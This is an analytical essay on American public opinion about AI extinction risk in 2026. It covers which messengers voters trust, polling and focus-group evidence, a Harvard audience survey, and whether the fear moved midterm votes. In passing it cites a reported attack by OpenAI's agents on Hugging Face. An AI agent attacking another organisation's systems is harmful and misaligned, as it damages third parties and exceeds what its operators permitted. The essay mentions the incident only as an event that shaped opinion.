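A listener who can't check a claim has to judge the person making it. Expertise helps because an expert may know something the listener doesn't. A financial or political interest counts against the speaker. Party matters because people tend to assume that someone who shares their politics also shares their values and isn't trying to trick them.

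An independent scientist should persuade people in both parties, provided neither party sees scientists as opponents. A company head has expertise but also an obvious stake in AI. A politician usually has little expertise and should persuade mainly their own side. For example, a warning from Bernie Sanders might make the risk of extinction more credible to Democrats and less credible to Republicans.

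A warning that harms the speaker can persuade more than one from a neutral expert. In the invented example used earlier for company motives, an executive's warning raised a voter's estimate of the danger from 10% to 14%, and a scientist's raised it to 33%. Now suppose a warning would cost the speaker so much that only 5% of such people would give a false one, while 90% would still give a true one. The voter's estimate becomes

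$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 67\%$$

This works only if voters believe the warning hurts the person giving it, which is debatable for AI executives. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argued that calling AI dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps with fundraising but frightens consumers. Voters could therefore reasonably disagree about whether a warning from Altman hurts him.

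A company's concern about AI is harder to dismiss when the company visibly sacrifices something for it. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults. People in both parties praised Anthropic for refusing to lift its safeguards for the military, and some thought better of the company because the government then blacklisted it. But people can admire this refusal without believing the company's forecasts about extinction.

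### Elon Musk

Musk has warned about AI for years, and his standing with each party has changed in that time. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 and announced his own AI company, xAI, within months. By September 2024 he was supporting Trump's campaign. NBC News found that month that 62% of Republicans had positive feelings about him and 14% had negative ones. Among Democrats, 6% were positive and 79% negative, and among independents, 31% were positive and 36% negative. Democrats' rating of him was a new low, so they probably thought better of him when he signed the letter.

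Musk then joined Trump's administration. In February 2025, 54% of adults had an unfavourable view of him (Sakla, 2025, *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg*). Falling out with Trump that summer lost him some Republican support and won him no visible sympathy from Democrats. In a July 2025 poll, his favourability was below 10% among Democrats, but he remained popular with Republicans, including those who didn't identify with MAGA (YouGov, *What Republicans think of Musk and Trump*).

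Musk's overall net favourability kept falling, from −7.9 points in March 2025 to −18.6 in March 2026, according to Silver Bulletin's average of polls, *How popular is Elon Musk?* (2026). Tan, Griffith and Schleifer's *Tech billionaires face tricky political waters after Democratic sweep* reports that he was back at the White House in September for a lunch about AI. He endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown the same month. After the midterms he said "I'm not MAGA", though he had given Republican candidates $474 million in that election cycle, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Truth Behind Musk's MAGA Snub* (2026).

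On these figures, Musk should be a much better messenger to Republicans than to Democrats, but Trump probably has more influence over Republicans. In the YouGov poll, 53% of Republicans said Musk's intelligence was far above average, and 42% said the same of Trump. But 70% said Trump's political views were closer to their own, while 7% said Musk's were. They were also far more likely to call Trump honest and trustworthy than to say so of Musk. When Musk backs a slowdown and Trump calls the danger a hoax, most Republicans will probably side with Trump, even if they think Musk knows more about computers.

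In spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies interviewers quoted Musk calling AI a "fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and a much greater danger than nuclear warheads, then asked people whether they trusted him to manage the risks. The warnings resonated with many respondents, but a majority did not trust him to manage the danger. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he warned about. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to do so.

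Those answers show that someone can believe Musk's warning without trusting him. But Slingshot Strategies found that people's views of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, depended mostly on what they already thought of him. A 75-year-old Democrat from New Jersey called him "hugely intelligent" but "deeply flawed" and self-serving. Someone with that opinion would accept his expertise but still question his motives for giving the warning.

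### Altman and Amodei

Two polls from 2026 differ on whether Amodei or Altman is the less trusted messenger. In a CNBC/Generation Lab survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34, about 76% did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI, compared with around 70% for Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang (Financial Express, *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*). But in a May poll of 1,566 registered voters, Altman's net rating was lower, at −51 compared with −33 for Amodei (Veleonis, *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust*, 2026).

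Age may explain part of the difference, and so may the way the questions were asked. In the youth survey, the trust and distrust figures for Microsoft's Satya Nadella add up to 100%, which suggests the survey didn't offer a "don't know" option. Someone who had never heard of Amodei could easily have answered that they didn't trust him. A net rating, by contrast, subtracts unfavourable answers from favourable ones, so people with no opinion don't affect it.

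Neither poll suggests that warning about AI has made an executive noticeably more or less trusted. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed a coordinated slowdown, and young people distrusted them about as much as they distrusted Altman. Among registered voters, Zuckerberg was the least popular of the four executives for whom Veleonis gave a figure, at −66, but people have many reasons to dislike him that are unrelated to his opinion of superintelligence.

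Party identity also puts these executives at a disadvantage with Democrats. Voters across the political spectrum assume most top tech CEOs are conservative, according to a Politico poll reported in California Political Review's *The tech industry has officially become Republican-coded* (2026). If party identity mattered most, an executive's warning should persuade conservatives more than liberals.

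The opposite happened in focus groups run by Engagious, a message-testing firm. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. The first round's script, tested on 28 and 29 July, argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

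Conservatives' cool response to the warning is surprising given Musk's popularity with Republicans. Axios reported that OpenAI also had a better reputation among Republicans than among Democrats that year. Perhaps conservatives like the companies but suspect them of wanting regulation that shuts out rivals, as Sacks had accused Anthropic of doing. A simpler explanation is that liberals were already more worried, so they would have found a warning from anybody plausible. The script also named all three men together, and Amodei's name might have put off a conservative who admired Musk.

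### Hinton and other scientists

Geoffrey Hinton comes closest to the ideal messenger. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, gave his most open warnings after leaving Google, and doesn't run an AI company. Unlike Musk, he isn't closely identified with either party.

Surveys about his profession give some idea of how people might receive him. Bryson Gillette, a polling and communications firm, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025 for the Future of Life Institute. In its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), AI researchers at universities were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, along with international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. Respondents who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted university researchers.

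One in five adults trusted nobody for such guidance. The share was 29% among conservatives and 31% among Republican women, so a scientist probably has a smaller receptive audience on the right. But 30% of people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact also trusted nobody, which suggests that people can become worried without a messenger they trust.

Party seems to affect people's views of AI scientists less than their views of climate scientists. Technology Networks' *Public Perceives AI Scientists As Less Prudent Than Climate Scientists* summarised an Annenberg Public Policy Center study of a national probability sample. People across the political spectrum had fairly similar views of AI scientists, and those views hardly changed between 2024 and 2025. People viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI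 scientists weren't careful enough about unintended consequences.

That criticism could help Hinton, because people who think AI researchers are reckless should find it striking when one of them says the work is too dangerous. The criticism would hurt him more if he were reassuring people. But the study measured opinion before the political fights of September 2026, and Republicans may see a scientist who now testifies beside Sanders as a partisan.

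The results for scientists in general also may not apply to a warning from Hinton. Voters who have never heard of him will rely on how he is introduced, and "Nobel-winning scientist" sounds quite different from "former Google executive".

Conservatives may also hear Hinton's warning through an outlet they already trust. The Blaze's *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason* cited his estimate of a 10% to 20% risk of human extinction alongside warnings from Musk and Amodei. The column compared the situation to Russian roulette in which the people loading the gun ask for trust. For its readers, the warning came partly from the conservative outlet itself, which presented the estimates as a reason to be uneasy about the people building AI.

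### Employees who leave

A departing employee's warning should be persuasive, because the employee has inside knowledge and gives up a salary to speak. It also attracts attention. On 10 September Axios reported that a "low-level" Anthropic employee of four months, evidently Jacob Coxon, had driven the national conversation with a warning that drew 142 million views on X. Far better-known people had been giving similar warnings for years.

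View counts on X are a poor measure of persuasion, since one person can account for several views and many viewers may have scoffed. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 39% of adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to The Straits Times. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on that 3-point rise is about 4 points. So the warnings by Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Altman and Musk had, at most, a modest effect on that measure within two weeks. They could have had a larger effect on fear of extinction, which the poll question did not cover.

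A sincere resignation is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose AI companies employ 3,000 researchers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming convinced of a danger that doesn't exist and quitting over it. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A single resignation would therefore be almost no evidence of danger, even if the researcher gave up a lot by quitting, because someone was very likely to quit even if there were no danger. A wave of resignations, or one by a person chosen in advance as a good judge, would be much stronger evidence.

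### Changing the speaker or the story

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether the same extinction warning came from Musk, Hinton, Altman or Amodei, though some studies come close. Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger described, not the speaker.

In its second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives in the script with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a "sizable persuasive effect" and said that what had seemed like fearmongering now seemed real. A documented event may therefore reach conservatives better than any of the three executives.

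The comparison isn't controlled, however, because the second script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. Either change might have helped. Engagious published no scores or sample sizes with these findings, and it was looking for messages that would build support for regulation. In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so an advocate might be able to build support for rules without persuading people that AI could cause extinction.

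*Paper Summary* describes a study in which American and Dutch participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about extinction from AI. The items included a 2023 video compilation of Musk's warnings and a CNN report on the physicist Stephen Hawking. They differed in wording, length and format as well as speaker, so if one moved opinion more than another, the speaker might not be the reason.

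A 2025 experiment randomised the messenger, but its subject was AI's effect on the environment. It gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, and included a control group that received none. The design would work just as well for warnings about extinction. The results, however, are a doubtful guide to how people would receive those warnings, because Democrats and Republicans already disagree strongly about environmental dangers and many have a settled view of the scientists who study those dangers.

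Toscano and Stone (2026) provide some of the groundwork for a test with named politicians and executives. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, they showed voters quotations about AI without saying who had written them. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must "cultivate moral discernment", and 44% agreed with Hawley that AI works against the working man. 38% agreed with an optimistic passage by Altman about scientific progress, 35% with Sacks's call to cut red tape, and 32% with Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation.

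Since voters didn't know who wrote the quotations, these figures measure reactions to the messages alone. A new survey could measure the effect of the messenger by showing the same quotations with names to a random half of voters and without names to the rest. Republicans might like Hawley's attack on AI more if they knew he wrote it, and Democrats might like it less, leaving the national figure unchanged. None of the quotations concerned extinction, so testing the warnings would require new ones.

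It would also need a very large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two speakers within one party, researchers would need roughly 1,500 people from that party for each speaker. Comparing Musk, Hinton, Altman, Amodei and an unnamed source in both parties would take about 15,000 people (1,500 × 5 × 2), before any allowance for weighting. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people, enough to compare only two speakers.

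### An evening at Harvard

An hour-long event can change minds, at least among people who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

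About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed surveys both before and after it. In each survey, they chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

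People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining participant had heard nothing about it before. The fall among self-described experts came from two people, so it could easily be chance. Participants also reported their familiarity only after the event, and someone who had just changed their mind might have decided they hadn't known much before.

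The audience was already unusually worried. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey had put a similar risk at 5%, though the researchers were not asked to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% did, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. People who had not chosen to attend an evening about the book might have been harder to persuade, or their views might have had more room to change.

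Random changes in people's answers would not make 29 people go up and only 6 go down. But the study had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think he wants, even anonymously. A comparison group that heard a talk on another subject, or one by a sceptic, would help separate the effect of Soares's arguments from that pressure. Soares also co-wrote the study. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

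The event can't show how much the messenger mattered either, because everyone heard Soares make the same case. A Harvard physicist's willingness to share the stage may have lent him some credibility, and a long conversation, unlike a post on X, gives a speaker time to answer doubts. The survey recorded attendees' occupations but not their party, so it can't show whether Soares would persuade Republicans.

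## Whether the fear affects votes

People who believe that AI could cause extinction may still not base their vote on it. In the poll Jain described, run by the online magazine The Argument, 27% of registered voters called extinction from AI likely, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents called extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2% of voters who called extinction likely and also ranked AI among their top two issues. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI that highly (2/27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4/73). Both figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction apparently made little difference to how highly people ranked AI. Most of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't think extinction was likely, so they presumably cared about something else, such as jobs.

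### Why someone might fear extinction and not vote on it

An issue gives people a reason to choose between two candidates only if they expect the candidates to handle it differently. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will cause extinction, whichever party wins. That belief gives her no reason to prefer either candidate, but a small difference in their plans for grocery prices does. A voter who thinks the chance is 1%, but that one party would halve it, has a much better reason to base her vote on AI.

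Some people doubt that anyone can do much to control AI. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who compared AI to *The Terminator*, also said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

When voters expect the disaster also matters. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that far more people thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years than within 10. House members serve two-year terms, so a voter who expects the disaster in 2060 may think a later Congress can deal with it. That is reasonable only if a later Congress could still prevent it.

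Many people may also hold the belief only weakly. Someone who had never considered the question might tell a pollster that extinction is likely and soon forget the answer. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for voters who don't see AI affecting their own lives. He noted that voters in the poll opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already most exposed to AI. This suggests that people want protection once a threat is close, though the threat here is to jobs.

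Interviewing the same people twice, a month apart, would help separate these explanations. Voters who hold the belief weakly should often change their answer, while those who think politicians are powerless should give the same answer again. The second group should also start to care more about AI if a candidate offers a plan they believe in.

Jain expects that a crisis could change opinion quickly. He compared AI with the Supreme Court's decision in 2022 to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, which had protected the right to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* would be unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because voters knew which party had appointed the justices, whereas after an AI disaster they might blame a company, the president or nobody in particular. The attack on Hugging Face in July was arguably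 a crisis, and AI still ranked low in the autumn.

### AI compared with other issues

Very few voters pick AI when pollsters ask them to name the country's biggest issues. In Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, 2% named AI as the biggest issue and another 2% named it second. By comparison, 45% named the cost of living first or second, and 30% named political corruption first or second.

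The September warnings did little to change this. After the midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote, and AI came last at 1%, its founder Brent Buchanan said at a webinar. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) also reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Voters who elected a politician because of grocery prices could therefore also want action on AI.

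Far more voters call AI important when they can name as many issues as they like. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, which put it 11th of 16 issues. The figure was 54% among supporters of Democratic candidates for Congress and 34% among supporters of Republican candidates.

This 20-point gap overstates how much more Democrats care about AI in particular, because they called most issues very important more often than Republicans did. Across the other 15 issues, the average was 59% among Democratic supporters and 47% among Republican supporters, a gap of 12 points, so only about 8 points of the gap on AI are specific to AI. This estimate depends on which issues Pew listed. It rises to about 11 points without the item on investigations into Trump, which hardly any Republicans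 considered important. AI ranked 9th among Democratic supporters and 12th among Republican supporters.

Quinnipiac's September poll found a far larger share, with nearly three-quarters of voters saying they were more likely to support a candidate who favours stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). The poll's analyst, Tim Malloy, described the question as a choice between someone who wants guardrails and to "slow it down a bit" and someone who is "more go, go, go". The question distinguished the candidates only by their views on AI, but real candidates also differ on abortion, taxes and Trump, so a voter who prefers one candidate's caution on AI may still vote for the other.

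| Poll in 2026 | What voters said about AI | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the midterms | It drove their vote | 1% |
| Puck, July | It is the biggest or second-biggest issue facing the country | 4% |
| The Argument, May–June | It is one of their top two issues | 6% |
| Pew Research Center, autumn | It is very important to their vote | 44% |
| Quinnipiac, September | They would be more likely to support a candidate who favours stricter guardrails | nearly 75% |

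Bryson Gillette's late-September survey of 1,000 registered voters has a similar problem. It found that 58% opposed companies building superintelligence and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) suggested that such fears could affect the midterms. The survey is good evidence that many voters find loss of control credible, but Cygnal's 1% is a better guide to how many people voted because of AI. AI may still have influenced some people who didn't name it as their main reason.

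### Which party voters trust on AI

Most voters who want something done about AI don't know which party to turn to. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party on the issue, far more than trusted either one. People who trust neither party have little reason to base their vote on AI, however dangerous they think it is.

Democrats won the midterms, but about half of the people who voted for their House candidates thought neither party was better able to handle AI, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*, which draws on CNN's voter poll. Of these voters, 65% expected AI mostly to hurt society. Only about six in ten identify as Democrats, which may explain some of their lack of faith in the party.

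Many voters had no opinion about Trump's record on AI in the summer. In Puck's July survey, 22% were unsure whether they approved of how he was handling it, compared with 3% for the economy, immigration and foreign policy. Disapproval was 47% in that survey and 67% in AP-NORC's in late September. The real rise may have been quite small, because 61% of the voters with an opinion in Puck's survey already disapproved.

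On data centres, Democrats have a clearer advantage. An exit poll by Hart Research gave them a 21-point lead on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which publicised the poll, campaigns on the environment, so there is reason for some caution about the exact number. A lead of some size is plausible, because voters can tell whether a politician has tried to block a data centre much more easily than whether one has made superintelligence less likely to escape.

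### The November voter poll

CNN's midterm voter poll, conducted by SSRS, seems at first to show that AI won votes for Democrats. The 23% of voters who called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote backed Democratic House candidates by 35 points (66% to 31%). Democrats led among all voters by about 10 points (roughly 54% to 44%), judging by the results for men and women in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026).

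The 66% to 31% result doesn't show that people feared extinction, because the item combines two subjects. Someone who feared higher electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone who feared superintelligence. Scripps News describes the item as "AI data centers", which has even less to do with extinction.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, reported that opponents of data centres mainly cited the environment, their quality of life and their bills. Only 13% cited distrust of AI, which is a much broader concern than fear of extinction. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

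The result also doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote, since Democrats may be more likely to call it crucial. Voters who called it crucial and voted Democratic were about 15% of the electorate (0.23 × 0.66), or 28% of Democratic House voters (15.2/54), which agrees with the Scripps News figure of fewer than three in ten. The same calculation for Republican House voters gives 16% (7.1/44). The result would still have been 66% to 31% if everyone had chosen a party for other reasons, and 28% of Democratic voters and 16% of Republican voters had then told the pollster that AI and data centres were crucial.

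There is some reason to think this happened. The 12-point difference between 28% and 16% is about the same as the average difference in Pew's survey, where Democrats called most issues very important more often than Republicans did. The two polls used different wording, so the match may be partly luck. CBS News (2026) also found that the issues voters considered crucial differed by party, with Democrats stressing the cost of living and Republicans stressing immigration enforcement.

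Voters who did not call AI and data centres crucial backed Democrats by only 2 or 3 points. The issue added about 7 points to the Democrats' national lead if the other 23% would otherwise have voted like them, but nothing if that 23% would have voted as they did anyway. The researchers in Talking Points Memo found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party. This suggests that the issue did help Democrats, although something else, such as concern about climate change, could explain both the opposition and the vote.

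Fear of extinction probably had a much smaller effect. Only about 2% of voters in The Argument's poll called extinction likely and also ranked AI in their top two. If AI shifted their margin toward Democrats by 32 points, the largest shift CNN's poll could support, it added about 0.6 points to the Democratic lead (0.02 × 32). The Argument's poll came before the attack on Hugging Face, so the share may have been larger by November, but even doubling it gives little more than 1 point. An effect of that size could decide only a very close race, such as the one for the Senate in Mississippi, where ABC News reported that only dozens of votes separated the candidates on the morning after the election.

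Effects this small are also hard to measure. Suppose a campaign showed an advertisement about extinction to a random half of a group of voters, and it raised the Democratic share of their vote by 1 percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need to survey about 39,000 people in each half.

### Candidates and ballot measures

Democrats Sherrod Brown and Gina Hinojosa made opposition to data centres central to their successful campaigns for a Senate seat in Ohio and the governorship of Texas, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans all ran on hard-line positions against the centres.

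These victories are weak evidence about AI's effect on votes, because the candidates also benefited from Trump's unpopularity. Jon Ossoff won easily in Georgia with speeches about corruption and prices. Alex Bores's defeat in New York is just as hard to interpret, because super PACs spent money on both sides.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", Mills reported. He thought they were not angry about any one thing that AI was doing. Younger union members in Michigan told him they worried about the careers they were just starting. A candidate could appeal to this feeling by talking about loss of control, but most of these voters seem to have meant control over their own lives.

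Local ballot measures are a better test of whether people will vote on an AI issue, because voters don't have to choose a party at the same time. In November, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 such contests. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said Democratic and Republican areas hardly differed in how they voted on them. In the CBS News exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

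A referendum on banning superintelligence would be the closest equivalent for the extinction warnings. Bryson Gillette's 58% suggests that one could pass, perhaps with many Republican votes. But a town that rejects a data centre can expect it to be built elsewhere, so its residents lose little access to AI. With a national ban, voters would give up whatever benefits superintelligence might bring, and opponents could remind them of this throughout the campaign.
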